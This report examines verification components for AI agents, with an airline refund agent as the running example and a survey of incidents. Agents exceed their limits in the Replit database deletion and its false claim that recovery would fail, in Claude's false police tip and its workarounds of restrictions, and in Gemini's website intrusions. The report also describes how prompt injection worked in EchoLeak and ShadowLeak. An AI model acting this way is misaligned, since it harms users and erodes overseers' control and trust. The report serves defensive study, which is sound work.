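# Which verification components give most assurance for ordinary AI products

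## The five components and what each is meant to guarantee

Companies increasingly deploy AI products that take actions, such as changing orders, sending mail and editing files, and an error can move money or destroy a record. Verification checks whether such a product meets its requirements. Its aim is assurance, which means confidence justified by evidence. That evidence can come from five components: several models that vote, fixed rules in ordinary code, signed logs, trusted hardware enclaves, and consensus among separate replicas of a program. They differ widely in cost, and each relies on its own assumptions about who is honest and what works.

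### The airline's service agent

An ordinary AI product consists of a model, the software around it, its tools and its data. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The company that deploys the product, called the operator, runs the software. This software gives the model its instructions and the customer's messages, and carries out the tool calls the model outputs. Tools are small functions, such as "look up this reservation", that read and change the company's records.

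An airline's service agent is a convenient example because researchers have studied one in detail. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built a simulated airline for testing agents in *τ-bench* (2024), and Barres, Dong and colleagues revised it in *τ²-Bench* (2025). Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's tools change the database by booking a reservation, cancelling one, sending a compensation certificate, or updating flights, passengers or baggage (*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, 2026). The setting is simplified, though *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) treats it as an approximation of real service operations.

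The agent works under a written policy. It may cancel a booking if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. If the passenger has already flown part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. Before it changes the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The refund goes to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

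Much of this policy exists only as text in the model's instructions. Yao and colleagues explain that the booking software rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile but leaves other rules to the agent. In the version by Barres and colleagues, the policy explicitly warns that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) calls this an enforcement gap. For example, a customer whose plans have changed might ask to cancel a 400-dollar economy ticket bought three weeks ago without insurance. None of the four conditions for cancellation holds, so the agent should decline. If the model requests the cancellation anyway, the software releases the seat and the refund goes out.

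The benchmark scores an agent on whether the database ends in the correct state and whether the customer received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass this test and still break the policy, for instance by acting without the customer's explicit confirmation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems build such an airline agent, keeps the same scoring. A language model also grades compliance with the policy, but that grade doesn't count toward the score. An airline that wants to verify consent therefore needs evidence about the agent's conduct as well as the final database.

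### Who can fail or cheat

The model can simply get things wrong. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for agents that write software, assumes that the model has no malicious aims but is prone to misalignment (pursuing something other than what people want from it), hallucination and manipulation. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls much the same assumption "honest but vulnerable". *Trident* (2026) treats all its language models as untrusted, and its guarantees cover only the ordinary code that checks their tool calls. This approach is safer because nobody has to determine the model's aims.

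In a prompt injection attack, outsiders plant instructions in text that the model reads. *Trident* assumes an attacker who controls the content of emails, web pages, files and the free-text parts of tool results, knows how the defence works, and can adapt the planted text to it. Both *Trident* and *What Guides the Agent?* assume that the user can be trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant but less so for the airline. Its agent works for the company, and a customer may want a refund that the rules do not allow, so customers count as outsiders too.

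The next threat comes from the operator and its staff. An employee can loosen a rule, delete an awkward log entry or leak a key, and the airline has a motive to alter the record in its own favor once a dispute with a customer begins. Designs differ in whether they address these threats. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which covers signed packages of instructions for agents, excludes attackers who have compromised the operator's signing key or its log storage. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) explicitly considers a compromised operator who acts without logging the action.

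The operator also relies on two other parties, the host and the model provider. The host, often a cloud provider, owns the machines and can in principle read or alter whatever runs on them. The model provider receives the conversations, including passenger details, and could expose them or quietly serve a different model from the one the operator chose. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of an autonomous agent, treats the hardware, the operating system, the infrastructure that runs the model and the model's weights (its learned parameters) as trusted. *AgentBouncer* likewise assumes the provider will not misuse or expose what it receives. This trust is often reasonable for an operator, which selected both companies and has contracts with them, but the airline's customers did not choose either company.

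### Hashes, signatures and guarantees

Several of the components depend on two pieces of cryptography. One is a hash function, which turns a message into a short digest of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, calls such a function secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. If someone changes "refund 40 dollars" to "refund 400 dollars", the digest almost certainly changes too.

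A log can use this to tie its entries together. Write e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on for the entries, and H for the hash function. Each entry gets a digest computed from its own content and the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Altering entry 40 changes its digest and every digest after it, so anyone who kept a copy of a later digest can see that the log no longer matches. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who controls the whole log can alter entry 40, recompute the digests from that point on and present a consistent chain.

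Digital signatures add a secret, the signer's private key, which has a matching public key that the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a signature, usually on the digest of the message, but anyone can check it with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signature reveals unauthorised changes, establishes who signed, and gives the recipient evidence to show a third party. These guarantees depend on the private key staying secret. If the airline signs its own log, others can use the signature to detect a hacker's later edits, but not a false entry that the airline signed itself.

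A guarantee states that if certain assumptions hold, a property holds in every case, including cases that an attacker designs. *Proof of Execution* (2026) is unusually explicit about its guarantee. It defines what counts as a valid record of an agent's actions, then proves that an attacker with realistic computing power can get a valid record for a forbidden execution only by forging a signature, finding two messages with the same hash, or benefiting from a failure in the deployment. Of its seven stated assumptions, two concern mathematics (unforgeable signatures and collision-free hashes), and five concern how the operator built and runs the system, such as whether the recording component is intact and the record complete.

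The mathematical assumptions can also fail. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement names no algorithms, so an operator who signs logs with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, the techniques in the 2023 signature standard, cannot tell whether those signatures are affected. According to the statement, the findings do not apply to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two post-quantum signature schemes that the US government approved in August 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A new log could use either from the start.

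A measured reduction is a weaker claim, that failures became rarer by a certain amount on a certain set of test cases. The reduction may not carry over to other cases, especially those an attacker picks after studying the system. Small failure rates also add up. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, which they define as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. An airline handles far more than 100 conversations, but even over 100 attempts, an agent that gets a task right 99 times in 100 has only about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding every time.

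A guarantee can cover something narrow, so it isn't always better evidence than a measured reduction. Code can ensure that no cancellation goes through unless the database shows that one of the four conditions holds. But code is little help in judging whether the agent explained the baggage rules correctly, and a measured reduction may be the best evidence available for that.

### The five components

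In ensemble checking, several models, or several runs of one model, judge an output or a proposed action, and software combines their votes. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) combines fixed rules, a statistical classifier and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its assigned goals, and raises an alert when the combined score drops too low. Like *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), it aims to combine signals that miss different errors. Voting among models measurably reduces errors but does not guarantee a correct result, and it helps less when the models' errors are correlated, meaning they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

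A policy gate is ordinary code that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and allows or denies it before it runs. In *NOMOS* (2026), the gate checks the tool, its arguments and a store of facts, then returns either "allow" or "block" with a reason. Facts come only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a false claim by the model that the customer has agreed does not affect the decision. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the airline policy as 14 rules. One permits the agent's tools, one fixes the form of a call, and the rest set requirements that a call must meet. A gate guarantees that no action breaks the coded rules if its facts are correct and it has complete mediation, meaning that no action can reach the outside world without passing through it.

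A signed log is a record whose entries carry digital signatures and form a chain of hashes. Each receipt in Gupta's system holds an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and result, the time and a signature. A signed log is meant to guarantee integrity, meaning that nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries since the system wrote them. Showing that the log is complete, with every event that belongs in it, takes more than signatures and hashes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the agent's log with one kept by a second writer, a component outside the agent's control, such as a mail gateway.

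These three light components run on ordinary machines, but they still need some separation from the agent they check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) puts the gate, its rules, the log and the auditor where the agent cannot write to them.

The heavy components are trusted enclaves and Byzantine consensus. A trusted enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its memory. The hardware or platform can issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program in the enclave. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, suggests that an agent could use an attestation to show that approved code did a calculation, such as working out a dose of medicine.

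Byzantine consensus is a protocol that lets replicas agree on one result even if a limited number of them behave arbitrarily or maliciously. For example, the airline, its payment company and other partners could each run a replica of the refund ledger, so that no company could rewrite it alone. The guarantee fails if too many replicas are faulty at once, and replicas can still agree on an incorrect refund.

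### Preventing, detecting and proving

Prevention and detection are two of the three services a component can perform. In the case of the 400-dollar refund, prevention means that the cancellation never runs. Detection means that someone at the airline finds the error afterwards, perhaps the next morning, when the money may be on its way and another passenger may have the seat. Gupta argues that detection alone cannot ensure safety, and therefore adds a controller that can block tools or pause the agent.

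Proof to an outsider is for people who do not take the airline's word, for example when the customer denies having agreed to the cancellation. In the scheme Salfeld-Nebgen describes, separate sources sign the facts an action depends on, fixed rules determine the decision, and a third party can later check the signatures and reapply the rules. The signatures show only that a source vouched for a fact, so the proof is weaker if the source was wrong or someone stole its key.

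| Component | Prevents a wrong action | Detects it afterwards | Proves to an outsider what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble checking | Often, if the vote comes before the action | Often, if models review past conversations | No |
| Policy gate | Yes, for the rules in its code | No, unless it also keeps a record | No |
| Signed log | No | Yes, if the entry exists and someone checks it | In part: the outsider must trust whoever writes and signs it |
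| Trusted enclave | Only interference with the program by the machine's owner | No | Which program was in the enclave |
| Byzantine consensus | Only a result that a few faulty replicas try to impose | Replicas that disagree with the rest, in some designs | What the replicas agreed on |

People who use an airline's service agent already trust the airline to some degree, since they give it their card details and expect it to honour the ticket. For a product like this, the question is which components protect best against the model's errors and outsiders' attempts to trick it, and how much the heavy components would add. The answer may be different where that trust is missing, such as when the airline's own log is the main evidence in a refund dispute, or when several airlines share a booking system and won't accept each other's records.

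## What goes wrong in ordinary AI products

A component is worth more to an operator if the failure it addresses happens often. Published cases since 2022 include wrong advice, deleted data, leaks and faulty servers. A tribunal, security researchers, the press and the companies involved reported most of these cases. The fault can lie with the model, an outside attacker, the operator, the model provider or the host, and often more than one contributed.

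### Wrong advice and wrong actions

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within a week and did not get the reduction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 dollars. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission"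 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

The ruling doesn't establish that a language model made the error. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it may not have used AI at all. The conversation took place almost three weeks before the public release of ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the wrong sentence. The airline's failure is much clearer, since Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case also shows that a chatbot's statement alone can cost an airline money, so a service agent that promises a 400-dollar refund may leave the airline liable even if the agent never cancels the booking.

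A case from July 2025 provides better evidence of model error. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which forbids any changes, and had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway, SFist (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

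When asked about the deletion, the agent produced messages saying it had "panicked". These messages are poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to what led to the action. Replit's changes are more informative. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes suggest that a plain-language instruction had been the main protection for the live data. Replit, as the operator, therefore shares the blame with the model.

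A third case happened on 18 July 2026, during Anthropic's own test of its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which described an unsolved murder and had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. The model submitted an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. Anthropic's instructions barred logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal details and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, which ABC News quoted in 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic was both provider and operator, and its rules failed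 to anticipate the model's error.

The police website's spam filter flagged the tip, and it was never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and the police say they heard about it on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone corrected it.

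The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Similarly, an airline's agent that cannot cancel an economy ticket might upgrade it to business class, where cancellation is allowed, and then cancel it. Each step might comply with the written policy, though the airline surely did not intend the result.

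### Planted instructions

Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works against widely used products. Known victims are much harder to find.

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. The security company Aim Security found it in 2025. An attacker only had to send an email with instructions planted in it. When the assistant later drew on that email, it followed the instructions, retrieved other data and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. The user did not need to click on anything, and the title of *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of its kind in a production system. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and reported no known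 exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The same paper describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of victims. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack that Ayush Paul demonstrated on the Claude chat product, which holds memories of a user's earlier conversations. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses the model could open to prevent such leaks, but Paul found a flaw in that design.

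An outside attacker causes this type of failure, but the attack succeeds because the operator has combined three things in one product: private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. An airline's agent has the first two by default, since it reads passenger records and customers' messages. It also has the third if it can send email, and may have it if it can open web pages.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that attackers have not used such flaws. With ShadowLeak, the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and networks could have missed it. Microsoft was in a better position to look because it runs the service that the attack passed through. Its statement is therefore some evidence, but it rules out only exploitation that Microsoft knew about.

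### Faults at the provider

An operator can also get worse results without changing anything. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the machines and software that run Anthropic's models for customers degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the bugs in unusual detail.

The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic on 29 August made the problem much worse, and at the peak, during one hour on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users could get one poor answer after another while most others noticed nothing. About 30 percent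 of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai characters. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. A model picks each word from a list of candidates with probabilities, and this bug sometimes dropped the most probable one. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

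Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but at first their complaints looked like normal variation, and the company didn't investigate until late August. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the bugs.

The bugs mostly did not affect customers who used Claude through cloud companies. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. An airline whose agent used Anthropic's own interface could have seen more wrong answers for weeks, even though the model name and its instructions had not changed. Anthropic says it never lowers quality to save capacity, but an operator has few ways to check this or to confirm which model it is getting.

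One case involves deliberate misconduct by insiders at a provider's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody reached customer data or took model weights. An operator would not have chosen these suppliers and might not know about them.

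### Why published incidents are hard to count

Incident databases collect such cases, but it is difficult to measure risk by counting their entries by cause, as the Replit case shows. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists it as a single incident with five reports, so the deletion isn't counted five times. But an entry also has to name a cause, and for this deletion both "the model ignored its instructions" and "the operator gave it access to live data" are correct. The proportion of model errors in a count therefore depends partly on how the people who classify the entries settle such cases.

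Entries can also be wrong. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a page in the OECD's monitor, contains AI-generated text that refers to "permanent data loss", although Fortune had reported that Lemkin got the data back.

A larger problem is which failures become public at all. The cases above came to light in quite different ways:

| Case | Who failed | Who brought it to light |
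|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot, 2022 | Operator, possibly also a model | The customer |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | Model and operator | The user |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Operator, whose design an outsider could exploit | Security researchers |
| Claude serving bugs, 2025 | Provider | Users, then the provider |
| Contractors' access key, 2026 | Provider and its suppliers' staff | An outside tip |
| False police tip, 2026 | Model and operator | The operator, after 72 days |

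Moffatt had lost money and had a screenshot, and Lemkin posted about the deletion on social media. But a customer who receives a refund against the rules has no reason to complain, and the airline may never notice the loss. Published incidents probably understate such errors, which is one reason researchers measure silent policy violations on benchmarks.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic appears often here partly because it publishes reports about its own failures, so its share of the cases doesn't show how its models compare with others. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it.

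Even a company that looks for failures can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These figures don't give a failure rate for products, because all four cases occurred in tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

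Tampering by an operator or a host is the least likely problem to be discovered, because whoever does it usually controls the evidence. If an airline edited its record of a conversation, a customer without a screenshot would have little proof of what was said. If a host copied passenger data from a machine's memory, the agent's behaviour might not change, and neither the airline nor its customers would have a reason to investigate.

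The number of published cases with a given cause is roughly the true number multiplied by the fraction that becomes public. Suppose, for illustration, that one model error in 1,000 becomes public but only one act of tampering in 100,000. Then 100 published model errors would imply about 100,000 in total. If there were also 100,000 acts of tampering, we would expect one published case, with about a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of seeing none. A public record with many model errors and no tampering would therefore be unsurprising even if the two were equally common.

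### Which failures are common

The evidence is strongest for mistakes by models and operators, which tend to occur together. In the Replit and police-tip cases, the model did something its user or operator would not have wanted, and the operator had not blocked it. Neither case required an attacker, exotic technology or bad intent. An airline that gives an agent refund tools and relies on written instructions is in much the same position, and should expect some wrong refunds.

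Attacks through planted text can succeed even against products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all have large security teams. How often criminals use these attacks is unknown. The airline's risk is probably higher than the few known victims suggest, because customers with a motive to cheat can write to the agent directly.

Provider faults seem less frequent, but one bug can affect many operators at once, and the 2025 case lasted weeks. The case involved ordinary engineering errors, with no sign that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone.

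None of these cases involves a host that read or altered a customer's data, or an operator that falsified its records. Such conduct is probably rarer than model error, because it takes a person with a motive, exposes that person to legal penalties, and could lose a cloud company its other customers. But this argument rests on incentives, and it is weaker for an operator in a dispute with a customer, when the operator's own staff may be the only people who would know if the log were changed.

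## How well several models check one another

In ensemble checking, the operator's software sends an item to several models, called judges, and each judge votes to approve or reject it. For the airline, the item could be the agent's request to cancel a booking, together with the conversation, the reservation and the written policy. Under a k-of-n rule, the cancellation goes ahead if at least k of the n judges approve. With five judges, k = 3 is a majority vote and k = 5 requires all five to approve. Byzantine consensus also counts votes, but only to settle which result the replicas will share.

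### What independent judges would achieve

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a vote can be more reliable than any single voter. If each voter is right more often than not, and voters make their mistakes independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Suppose that nine judges are each right 80 percent of the time. The majority is wrong if five or more of them err on the same case. Adding up the probabilities for five, six and seven errors (eight and nine hardly matter) gives

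0.0165 + 0.0028 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.02

So the panel errs about 2 percent of the time, against 20 percent for one judge.

This calculation multiplies the judges' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Language models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and a confusing case tends to confuse all of them. A customer's message that makes a change of plans sound like a medical emergency may mislead nine judges as easily as one.

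### Why nine judges were worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a real panel of models falls short of a panel of independent judges. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94 percent accurate by majority vote. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8 percent accurate.

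To express this loss as a number of votes, Kohli gives each judge a list with a 1 for every case it got wrong and a 0 for every case it got right, then computes the correlation φ between each pair of lists. If two judges' errors are independent, φ is 0, and if they err on exactly the same cases, φ is 1. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of φ is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than three votes.

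Unanimous answers were also weaker evidence than they might seem. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290, or 90.9 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time instead of 9.1 percent.

Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time and worth 1.99 votes. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

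Stronger models have since replaced the ones Kohli tested, but they may not be any better at checking one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models from three companies made trading calls on the same shares and dates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models together were worth only 1.03 independent votes.

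### The error that more judges cannot remove

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate what happens as a panel grows. In their simplest model, judge i's assessment of a case is the sum of two random parts:

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

All judges share W, while εᵢ belongs to judge i alone. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the fraction of the variation that the judges share. A judge errs if Zᵢ lands above the cutoff Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the chance that a single judge is right and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a very large panel, the private parts cancel out and the majority errs whenever the shared part alone exceeds the cutoff. The probability of this is

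Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

For p = 0.8 the cutoff is 0.84, and for ρ = 0.6 the square root is 0.77. Dividing gives 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is about 0.14. An infinitely large majority would therefore still err about 14 percent of the time, against 20 percent for one judge. Most of the small improvement comes from the first few judges:

| Judges, each right 80% of the time | Majority errs if errors are independent | Majority errs if ρ = 0.6 |
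|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 9 | 2% | 15% |
| Infinitely many | 0% | 14% |

A ρ of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether evidence supports a claim, a mathematical solution is correct, a program works or an answer is true. Among downloadable models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Asking one model several times was much worse, because it mostly gave the same vote each time. The median ρ between runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority of three runs hardly improved on one.

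The correlations ρ and φ are easy to confuse. ρ describes the judges' hidden assessments, while φ describes their visible record of right and wrong answers. For judges who are right 80 percent of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37, which is close to what Kohli measured. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of the resulting error. Using φ in a formula meant for ρ gave a prediction that a group of models would all fail together on 0.16 percent of questions, while the correct calculation gave 2.1 percent.

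Chen counted the competition mathematics problems that all 67 models in the group got wrong, and the true figure was higher still, at 5.2 percent. If β is the share of such questions, no vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − β. Correlations between pairs of models cannot determine β because they don't capture how often all the models fail at once, so an operator has to count those cases directly.

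On hard programming problems β was 7.9 percent, and on science questions with free-form answers it was 12.7 percent. All three figures rest on few failures (17, 5 and 10), so the true rates could be quite different. When Chen gave the models the same science questions in multiple-choice form, β was close to zero. That result gives the airline little assurance, even though a vote to approve or reject looks more like multiple choice. Among dozens of models choosing from a few options, one will often pick the right answer by luck, and the majority will then outvote it.

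### When the best judge beats the panel

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

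The researchers attribute the result to these shared errors. The models' unequal quality probably contributed too, since the weakest model answered only 57.7 percent of the questions correctly and its vote counted as much as the best one's. Chen tested every possible panel of three from a group of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the panel's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

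An operator should therefore test each judge alone, on past cases with known answers, before paying for a panel. A few hundred cases may be enough to measure how alike the judges are, since Kohli's estimate settled after about 200. Cleverer ways of combining the votes are a poor substitute for this testing. The established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights.

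Operators without such cases cannot tell which judge is best. A panel can then be a sensible choice, because it usually beats its average member and protects against picking a bad judge.

### What a better panel can add

Some studies find that panels help. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a study in which a panel of smaller models from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), judges checked software designs against lists of criteria. The majority verdict from nine judgments agreed with each of two human reviewers about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did. There was little room for a larger gain, since the two reviewers agreed with each other on only 89.6 percent of the criteria.

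The choice of models for a panel also matters. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers to ordinary chat prompts together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. The less two models' answers had in common, the fewer wrong answers they tended to share on unrelated tests. Under majority vote, the most diverse five-model panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable panels. The improvement is modest, but an operator can use this method without knowing any correct answers.

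Chen also found that using different models helped when they were about equally good. On hard questions, a panel of three such models beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

Buying from different companies is only a rough way to get diversity. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all crossed company lines, with Claude and Gemini the most alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families may achieve so little. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at the rate

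p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each have an error rate of 20 percent and their errors correlate at φ = 0.37, both are wrong on about 10 percent of cases: 4 percent that would occur even if their errors were independent, plus 6 percent from the correlation. Reducing φ to 0.30 lowers the total to 8.8 percent, whereas reducing both error rates to 15 percent lowers it to 7 percent. In this example, making the judges somewhat more accurate helps more than making them somewhat more different. When Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 models, mixing model families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the rate of shared false acceptances, which fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models' verdicts and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

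### Choosing the threshold and calling a human

A majority is often the wrong threshold, because wrongly approving a request and wrongly rejecting one rarely cost the same. Suppose three judges, each right 80 percent of the time and with ρ = 0.6, vote on 1,000 cancellation requests, of which 100 break the policy. Each wrong refund costs the airline $400. If rejections are final, each wrongly refused customer costs $100 in complaints and lost business. The airline can instead send every rejected request to an employee, who decides it correctly for $5 per request.

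| Approvals needed | Wrong refunds | Valid requests rejected | Cost if rejections are final | Cost if an employee reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 37 | 57 | $20,400 | $15,200 |
| 2 of 3 | 17 | 153 | $22,100 | $8,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 6 | 329 | $35,500 | $4,700 |

The prices are invented, but the pattern applies generally. If rejections are final, requiring only one approval is cheapest. Once a human can correct a rejection at low cost, it makes sense to require all three approvals. A majority vote is not the best rule in either case.

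Li and Hai combine these considerations into one number, κ. It is the ratio of bad to good requests, multiplied by the loss from accepting a bad one divided by the loss from rejecting a good one. The higher κ is, the more judges should approve a request before it is accepted. They chose thresholds using half of their items and tested them on the other half. The average loss on their scale was 60.25 with a majority vote. It fell to 52.50 with thresholds based on κ and each judge's error rates, treating errors as independent, and to 50.77 when they also modelled the correlations between errors. About 82 percent of the improvement came from the first step, which requires only a count of each judge's errors, the share of bad requests and a rough estimate of the loss from each kind of error.

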